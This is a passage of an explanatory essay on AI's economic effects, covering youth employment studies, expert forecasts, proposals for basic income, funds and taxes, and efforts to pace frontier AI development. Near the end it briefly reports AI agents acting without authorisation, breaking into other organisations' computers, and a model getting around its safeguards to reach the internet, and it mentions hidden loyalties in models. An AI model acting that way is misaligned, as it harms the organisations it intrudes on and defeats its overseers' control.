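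Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or be dismissed than before, so the gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The gap was largest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them work. One possible reason for the gap is that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge that comes with experience.

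Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

### AI, education or remote work?

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested other explanations. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth |
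|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

With all three adjustments, chance could explain the remaining gap. Adjusting for education may remove some of AI's effect, because AI could be harming graduates by doing what universities teach. But something else may also have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic.

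The Google economists Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the decline in AI-exposed occupations is not an early warning of AI's effects, because these occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground to others before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the boom had worn off by November 2022, and that the later fall took exposed jobs about 17 points below their earlier position.

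A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points at the ADP firms but 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's clients in the study include few very small firms. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also say that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis.

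Remote work is the strongest rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in the junior share of new hires. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Jobs that people can do from home tend to be jobs that AI could do. On its own, a large increase in either factor predicted that the junior share would fall by about 5 percentage points by 2025. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

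Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners need supervision, and people learn less from colleagues they rarely see. Lambert and Schindler also compared similar firms and found that those that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors. The economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. A New York Federal Reserve analysis likewise found that remote work, not AI, explained the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

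Young people without degrees have also had more trouble finding work over the past three years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* cites this as evidence that AI is not the main cause, because fewer of them work in jobs exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to reproduce Lambert and Schindler's analysis with payroll data and still found an effect of AI. One team measures junior hiring by age and the other by the level of the role, and online CVs may miss people whom payrolls include. Remote work is a convincing explanation for a decline that began in early 2022, but a less convincing one for a gap that was still widening in 2026, years after most firms had settled into office or hybrid work. AI probably accounts for some of the later decline, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

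The two causes may also have worked together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning), Deming argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate digital tasks, which AI could then take over more easily.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two countrywide studies, one from Denmark and one from the United States, that found no clear link between AI and total employment. It also describes losses in narrow markets, such as a freelance platform where writers' monthly earnings fell by about 5 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release.

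### More code, but fewer finished products

In September 2023 only 3.7 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The bureau later broadened its question, and by the summer of 2026 the figure was 22 per cent, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. The figure is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a firm that uses a chatbot to write the occasional email counts the same as one that has automated most of its office work.

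Programmers adopted AI early, and their experience shows that doing more work does not always produce much more output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it. If AI speeds up only the coding, these other steps take up most of the time.

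Output per hour in American business rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average growth since late 2019 at 2.2 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began before most firms had any AI to use, and the economist Gregory Daco says in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026) that the gains so far predate AI.

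### A slow transition or the start of a fast one?

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow adoption to have small effects on the whole economy, but the first years of a very fast transition would look the same. Suppose machines now do 1 per cent of the work that people used to do. If their share rises by one percentage point a year, they will do 2 per cent after one year, 4 per cent after three and 7 per cent after six. If it doubles every year, the figures will be 2, 8 and 64 per cent. The two paths are identical after a year and hard to tell apart for some time after that, because ordinary booms and recessions also affect employment.

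Labour's share of income is a poor early indicator because it was falling long before AI. In the business sector, it fell from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). By the third quarter it was 53.0 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* lists older causes, including cheap computers, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gave a lower figure than the supposed third-quarter record, so the bureau must have revised the second-quarter figure. A fall of several percentage points within a year or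 two would be much harder to explain without AI.

Wages in jobs exposed to AI are a more specific sign of its effects, but employers rarely cut pay when they can hire fewer people instead. Even if wages rise, they could later collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Faster productivity growth would show that AI was having a large effect, but it would appear only after firms had reorganised their work.

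AI's contribution to AI research could give an earlier signal. Cunningham and his co-authors ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their basic model, this happens if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of further improvement. It is usually well below 1, because the easiest discoveries come first. The same 1 per cent improvement makes models *b* per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of extra capability speeds up research by *c* per cent. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5, progress slows when *c* is 1, because the total is 0.8. It accelerates when *c* is 2, because the total is 1.3.

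Cunningham and his co-authors estimate from the available data that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The actual gain seems to have been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent and four times as productive at 15 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate is very rough because it relies on engineers' reports about their own work, but the researchers think the figure has been rising.

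This is probably the best early indicator of the four, but it mainly concerns the speed of AI research. Models might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at nursing or running a hotel. Even if AI wrote nearly all the code, a shortage of chips could still limit progress. Cunningham and his co-authors want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If research sped up, and pay and employment then fell among experienced workers in exposed jobs, that would be strong evidence of a fast transition.

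### What economists and AI researchers expect

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab published "We Must Act Now" a month later. The two are compatible, because someone could expect no net change and still worry that millions of people will have to change jobs, or think that large losses are unlikely but worth preparing for. The survey was also small enough that one economist changing their answer would shift the result by about six percentage points.

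The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts about AI. It also surveys superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who held both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent.

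The institute also surveyed economists, AI specialists and superforecasters about the American economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The economists mostly expected growth to stay near its historical rate. Even if AI advanced rapidly by 2030, they expected growth to rise by only a percentage point or two, far short of the 18 per cent a year in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. They did expect labour force participation to fall from about 62 per cent today to around 55 per cent by 2050.

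In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and that the wording strongly influenced their answers.

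The respondents' answers about extinction have a similar problem. The survey asked different groups of them for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from different causes.

| Cause | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

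Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control cannot be more likely than one from AI advances in general. The averages are well above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. About 15 per cent of those contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey shows that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but the 5 per cent figure does not measure how large the risk is.

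Other groups give lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated what AI would be able to do. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. AI Impacts also asked in 2022 when machines would be able to do every task, and the forecast date was 2060. A year later, the forecast date was 2047.

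Some forecasts have overestimated how quickly AI would replace workers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. AI is now useful for reading scans, but hospitals still struggle to find enough radiologists. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment. American unemployment was slightly lower in November 2026 than when he spoke, though his forecast still has several years to run.

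Superforecasters' poor record of predicting AI abilities is a reason to give less weight to their low estimates of extinction risk. It doesn't show that the higher estimates are right, because extinction also depends on what goals AI systems would have and how people would respond.

### Why economists and AI researchers disagree

AI researchers see abilities improve from month to month and tend to focus on what models will soon be able to do, while economists have seen many impressive technologies take decades to affect output and tend to focus on what firms will do with them. The institute's survey suggests that disagreement about growth is more about how firms will use AI than about what AI will be able to do. People who expected similar progress in AI still differed widely over its economic effects.

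Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and values. On both extinction and employment, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what would happen next and what would cause it, and seldom about present facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and language models may misread what people leave unsaid.

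In one comparison of their views, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether displaced workers would find new work without government help, whether a few people would receive most of the gains, and whether a change that benefits people on average is good enough if some people end up much worse off.

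## Proposals for sharing income and governing the transition

If people could no longer live on wages, they would need another claim on what machines produce. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital, from charity, which gives none, to citizen ownership of machines, with the power to switch them off.

### Who could stop the payments?

If income were shared only through charity, the owners of the machines could stop giving whenever they liked. Americans give about 2 per cent of GDP to charity, a share that has changed little in decades, and much of it goes to churches, universities and hospitals. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

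A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment that the state makes to everyone, without conditions. Under a UBI, people would influence the owners of capital only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. A government could cut the payment in any budget, as Alaska's governor did with the state's oil dividend. Cash trials show how people spend the money, but not whether governments would keep paying it. The state might also have to stop people from borrowing against future payments, so that nobody could sell a lifetime's income for a lump sum.

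A sovereign wealth fund lets the state own shares and use the returns for public services or payments to citizens. As a shareholder, the state can vote on a company's decisions and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. But a government can spend the fund or ignore the public's wishes about it. Norway and Kuwait both have large funds, and Norwegians have far more say over theirs. A very large fund would also put many companies under the control of whoever runs the state.

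Universal basic capital (UBC) gives every citizen income-earning assets, such as shares. Berggruen and Gardels support it in *Universal Basic Capital* because they think wages may no longer spread prosperity as well as they used to. The dividends go straight to the owners, so a government would have to confiscate property to stop them. People could still lose their shares by selling them, as many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers for a few dollars. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) therefore argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate these holdings. That would keep ownership equal, but a share that its owner cannot sell is more like a state pension than ordinary property, and a later government might treat it as one.

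Small shareholders also find it hard to act together. If 100 million people own 40 per cent of a company between them, one person with 20 per cent may have more influence than they do. A democratic government that voted all the public's shares as a block could give citizens more control, so Trammell and Ho's ordering is not a strict ranking.

Trammell and Ho's most extreme option gives each citizen particular machines and a device to stop or destroy them. A government that wanted to end the arrangement would have to seize or disable the devices. Nobody has tried this. One risk is that anyone who hacked the devices could shut down the water supply. Another is that owners could build new machines without the devices. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and use it mainly to show what secure control would involve.

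Trammell and Ho give several possible reasons for the state to buy shares on people's behalf, even though people with a basic income could buy their own. Many people would save too little, and a large fund can make investments that individuals cannot. Widespread ownership might also protect people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few owners to dominate politics.

### What $10,000 a year would cost

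The United States produces about $32 trillion a year and has about 340 million people. The size of a basic income is

payment per head = tax share × GDP ÷ population

so a tax of 10 per cent of GDP would pay everyone, including children, about $9,400 a year. A payment of $10,000 would cost $3.4 trillion, or 10.6 per cent of GDP, in addition to existing taxes of about a quarter of GDP. It could replace some existing benefits, but $10,000 is well below the official poverty line of roughly $16,000 for someone who lives alone. If AI made the economy ten times as large at constant prices, a tax of about 1 per cent of GDP would be enough for the same payment.

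A fund that paid for it out of investment returns would need

fund = payment × population ÷ real return

At a real return of 4 per cent, a fund would need $250,000 per person to pay every American $10,000 a year. The total is $85 trillion, which is more than two and a half times America's GDP and about half of American households' net wealth. Norway's fund holds more per person, about $360,000, but Norway has under six million people and a lot of oil. If the American government invested $640 billion a year, or 2 per cent of today's GDP, and spent none of the returns, building the fund would take about 47 years.

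A fund that pays out its whole real return never grows, so its payments would fall further behind other incomes. To keep up, it has to reinvest enough to grow as fast as the economy. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, a fund earning 4 per cent can pay out only 2 per cent, so it needs $500,000 per person to start with a payment of $10,000 a year. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, capital eventually earns about 40 per cent a year after depreciation and the economy grows by 18 per cent. The fund could then pay out 22 per cent, so the same starting payment would require only about $45,000 per person. A government would do best to buy its shares before other investors expected such returns and bid up the price.

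Shares in AI companies would not support many people at today's prices. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If the whole company were divided equally among Americans, each would have about $4,400, which would pay $176 a year at 4 per cent.

The shares make more sense as insurance. If AI replaced most workers, the AI companies' value might rise sharply as wages fell, and if AI did not replace them, people would still have jobs. But the profits might go to chip makers, landowners or companies that do not exist yet, so a broad fund would be safer than one that held only today's AI companies.

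### What to tax when wages shrink

Governments usually tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so they would collect a smaller share of national income as income shifted from workers to owners of capital. If the tax rate were 30 per cent on wages and 15 per cent on capital income, a fall in labour's share from 60 to 30 per cent would reduce revenue from 24 to 19.5 per cent of national income. Total revenue would still rise by more than 60 per cent if the economy doubled, but many more people would need support.

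Every alternative has its own means of escape.

| What the government taxes | How people avoid the tax | How the government can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | Record them in a low-tax country | Tax companies according to where their customers are |
| Wealth | Understate its value or move it abroad | Use market prices, and tax profits as well |
| Chips, data centres and robots | Build them in another country | Agree on common rates, or sell permits before construction |
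| AI use, by the token (a short piece of text) | Run a model privately, or change how it divides text | Tax computing power or revenue instead |
| Land | Attribute its value to the buildings on it | Value land and buildings separately |
| Electricity | Generate it on site or move abroad | Meter private power stations |
| Consumption | Spend abroad or hide sales | Collect the tax at each stage of production |

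Software profits are especially easy to move. A company can give a foreign subsidiary the rights to its model and pay it large fees, so little profit remains at home. The tax expert David Gamage, whose ideas appear in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), would treat the company and its subsidiaries as one business. If that business earned $100 billion and made 40 per cent of its sales in the United States, the American government could tax $40 billion, no matter where the company recorded its profits. Gamage would add a low tax on business wealth, because companies can manipulate reported income more easily if the government taxes only income.

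Landowners cannot avoid a land tax by moving their land, but for now the tax would raise too little to support everyone. Owners of land and other natural resources receive about 5 per cent of income from them, so even if the American government took all of it and shared it equally, each person would get only about $4,700 a year.

Growiec and colleagues compare these taxes in a simple model of production,

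*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

where *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital, *H* is human mental work and *AI* is the work of AI software. Machines are useless without instructions, and instructions are useless without machines. While AI cannot do some essential tasks, people remain scarce and keep a large share of income. Once AI can do everything, instructions become plentiful and the economy runs short of chips, robots and other equipment, whose owners end up with nearly all the income.

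In this model, a tax on tokens could reduce inequality at first, but it would eventually raise almost nothing because hardly any income would go to software. Growiec and colleagues prefer UBC or a basic income funded by a capital tax. Both can spread income equally well, but under the tax, the original owners keep their capital and have good reason to hide it and to lobby against higher payments.

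That ranking depends on competition between AI companies, which the model leaves largely unspecified. If two or three companies had the only AI models worth using, they could charge far more than the cost of running them. Much of the income would then go to software after all, and a government that taxed only hardware would leave it untaxed.

Consumption taxes are a promising compromise while people still do much of the work. They discourage investment less than capital taxes do, and all 38 OECD countries except the United States already have a value-added tax. Poor people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax alone takes a larger share from them, but dividing the revenue equally among everyone can reverse this. Suppose one person spends $20,000 a year, another spends $200,000, and both pay a 10 per cent tax. If the government splits the $22,000 equally between them, the poorer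 person gains $9,000 and the richer one loses $9,000. The tax would fail if AI systems used most of the economy's output to build more chips and robots, since none of that would count as consumption.

Under the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence to 2040, governments would cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to companies and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Companies would pay before building the machines, and would find permits harder to avoid than a tax as long as inspectors could monitor the factories. But a government that depended on permit sales might be tempted to loosen the cap, which is also meant to slow development.

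### Plans from the AI companies

Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States in June, the first from a leading AI developer, according to Brookings. The framework's proposals depend on how high unemployment rises.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, training grants, help for people who take lower-paid jobs, and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
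| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people who have used it up, and rules to slow the loss of jobs |
| Above any previous peak | Long-term support at a common level, new taxes, and perhaps a basic income, a sovereign fund or shares in AI companies |

Anthropic wants governments to watch wages and the number of people in the labour force as well as the unemployment rate. Gizmodo notes that American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 2009 and reached 25 per cent in 1933. It was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, but the rate can stay low while jobs disappear. Suppose 95 people have jobs and 5 are looking for one, so unemployment is 5 per cent. If ten workers lose their jobs and ten of the 15 people now out of work stop looking, the rate rises only to 5.6 per cent, although employment has fallen by more than a tenth.

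The investment accounts would build on existing federal ones, into which the government puts $1,000 for each newborn child. Anthropic wants to widen eligibility and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. It accepts that the accounts grow too slowly to replace wages lost soon. At a real return of 4 per cent, the initial $1,000 would take 141 years to become $250,000.

The framework gives the least detail about the most serious case. It lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, but Anthropic says it isn't ready to recommend any of them, and it promises to pay its "fair share" without naming a rate. Anthropic published the plan while it and OpenAI were preparing to go public, according to Fortune (2026), so it had an interest in reassuring voters and politicians. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* promises $350 million for research and fellowships, about a dollar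 for each American and less than half a per cent of the $81.3 billion the company raised in November. Still, several of the listed taxes would cut Anthropic's own profits, and a company interested only in publicity might have left them out.

Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at Google DeepMind, which has a similar interest, assess eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*. They judge each policy by whether it gives people power, protects their welfare, works in different scenarios and is practical to introduce. These aims can conflict. For example, a generous payment from an unaccountable government would protect people's welfare but give them no power.

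A Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 policies and favours a negative income tax, which pays people less as they earn more. For example, a government might pay $12,000 to someone with no income and reduce the payment by 40 cents for each dollar they earn, so it ends when they earn $30,000. This costs less than a basic income while most people work, and is much the same as one for people who cannot find any work. The researchers rated the policies with an automated method, so the result depends on that method's assumptions, not on evidence from people's experience.

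### Countries without AI companies

Korinek expects the problem of sharing income to be most severe between countries. Growiec and colleagues' model shows why measures of inequality within a country could be misleading. If foreigners own the machines, the profits go abroad rather than to the country's own rich, so its people may be more equal but are also poorer.

A country without AI companies could still tax its residents when they buy foreign AI services, but this is difficult if the foreign government objects. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies after the United States broke off trade talks over it. A poorer country with fewer exports would have less bargaining power, unless it acted with other countries or controlled something that AI companies needed, such as minerals.

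A government could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund does. This would protect countries that already have money to invest, but poor countries would need transfers, and many lack a way to deliver them. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52 per cent of the world's people have any social protection.

A minimal global income would cost little relative to world output. GiveDirectly's Kenyan payment is 75 cents a day, or about $274 a year. Paying that to all 8.2 billion people would cost about $2.2 trillion a year, a little under 2 per cent of world output, though the money would buy much less in most places than in rural Kenya. If the United States paid for all of it, the cost would be about 7 per cent of its GDP, many times what rich countries now give in aid.

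### Is more output the right aim?

Post-growth economists question whether a much larger economy is worth the danger of building it. They want governments to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. They see AI risk as partly an economic problem, because companies under pressure to grow will take chances with safety. They favour "satisficing", or stopping once a result is good enough. For example, a health service might use AI until nobody waited more than a week for an appointment, and then stop adding data centres.

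Those who propose giving up growth as a goal are right that rich countries can share more without waiting for a boom. The United States could pay everyone $10,000 a year from its present output if voters accepted the taxes. But poor countries still need far more goods and services, and giving up growth as a goal would not end the race to build AI, because countries can race out of fear even without a growth target. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads because they feared each other.

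### Act now or wait?

The best argument for acting early is that people are better able to demand lasting rights while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Funds and investment accounts also need years to grow. Acemoglu, who has long doubted that AI will do much for productivity, told Guggenheim (2026) in *AI’s Economic Reckoning* that AI is likely to displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. That would justify a good deal of preparation even if full automation never came.

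The argument for waiting is that different futures need different policies. In Cheng and Schaal's *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026), people who expect ordinary technological change argue for retraining, while others want a basic income. Paying firms to keep their staff might save many jobs in a short slump, but in a permanent change it would tie people's incomes even more closely to disappearing jobs. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner therefore study several combinations of productivity growth, job loss and inequality instead of one forecast.

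A law that takes effect only when conditions change could partly address both concerns. For example, it could pay a dividend of 0.5 per cent of GDP for each percentage point by which labour's share of income fell below 50 per cent. The share is now about 53 per cent, so the law would cost nothing today. If the share fell to 40 per cent, everyone would receive about $4,700 a year at present GDP.

Such laws don't always work as intended. Since 1970, a US programme has extended unemployment benefits when unemployment is high, but it can start too late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. A later legislature could also repeal the dividend, although repealing a payment that people expect is harder than never introducing one.

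### Windfalls and concentrated control

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", in which AI companies promise to give away part of any profits that are enormous by historical standards. For example, a company might promise 20 per cent of its profits above 1 per cent of world output. If its profits reached 2 per cent of world output, about $2.4 trillion at today's prices, it would owe $240 billion, or $29 for each person on Earth. Signing costs companies little because they will probably never have to pay. A company that did owe money would have a very strong reason to avoid paying, for instance by moving profits to a company that had not signed.

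OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled it. In 2025 it abolished the caps and gave the nonprofit about 26 per cent of the company. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under the 100-times cap. If the company ended up worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but its new stake would be worth $260 billion. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the cap, but its new stake would be worth $1.3 trillion. The new arrangement therefore gives the nonprofit more in an ordinary success, but much less in the extreme case the cap was meant for.

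Sharing income does not stop a few people from using AI to seize power. Governments could try to prevent the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe by requiring military AI systems to refuse illegal orders, having independent auditors search models for hidden loyalties, and giving courts and opposition parties AI as good as the executive's. Competition authorities could also stop one company from buying its rivals. Breaking up AI companies could make a seizure of power less likely, but more competitors can lead to a more reckless race to develop AI.

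### Pacing the frontier

"Pacing" means limiting how fast companies develop more powerful AI without stopping development. Employees of the leading companies called for it in an open letter in July 2026. There was still no formal agreement to slow down in August, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). The White House was planning to vet the most powerful models before release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body to test them. Concern grew during 2026 as AI agents repeatedly acted without authorisation, including by breaking into other organisations' computers.

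On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

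On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it to develop more capable ones. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, but smaller research projects continued.

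The 14-day wait would slow development very little. If a company trained a new leading model every four months, the wait would cover about 12 per cent of the time between models, and researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Amodei wants a law that starts with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would cover half to three quarters of that time. He also wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run, and regulators to be able to block dangerous models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job.

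OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limit would rise as companies proved that their safeguards work. One measure it suggested is perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. A model that predicts text well is also not necessarily dangerous, so regulators would need direct tests of what it can do.

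UA.News reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposes slowing down. His company would sell fewer chips if its customers built fewer models. President Trump was also sceptical. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, and business loses influence when voters start paying attention.

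The leading companies could nevertheless profit from a slower race. Each new model costs more than the last, so they would save a lot if everyone waited. Anthropic's shares rose by 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay, although other news that day may have helped. This financial interest is a reason to let someone other than the companies write the rules, though it doesn't make Amodei's safety argument wrong.

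### Which promises bind a rival?

A company that pauses does not oblige others to do the same, and Anthropic says in its economic framework that a firm that slows down alone will lose its market to the others. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not have to pause unless it had a significant lead. This rule makes sense for one company, but if every company adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race. Anthropic's later delay shows that a company can still choose to wait, at least for a few weeks.

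On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that breaks its promise may lose customers or staff, but that is a weak deterrent if it expects that breaking it will put the company ahead of its rivals.

Companies could sign a binding contract to slow down together, but this may count as a cartel under competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Legislation would avoid that problem and cover companies that refuse to sign, which is why Amodei wants Congress to set the pace. He has not said how powerful a model must be before the rules apply. A threshold that is too high would exempt a dangerous competitor, while one that is too low would make small companies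 pay for audits they don't need.

American legislation would still not bind Chinese companies. In September the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. These could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they do not limit what either may build. A treaty that set limits would need inspections. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide, so inspectors could count chips and measure power use. They would find it much harder to detect a better algorithm that let a country train a powerful model on fewer chips.
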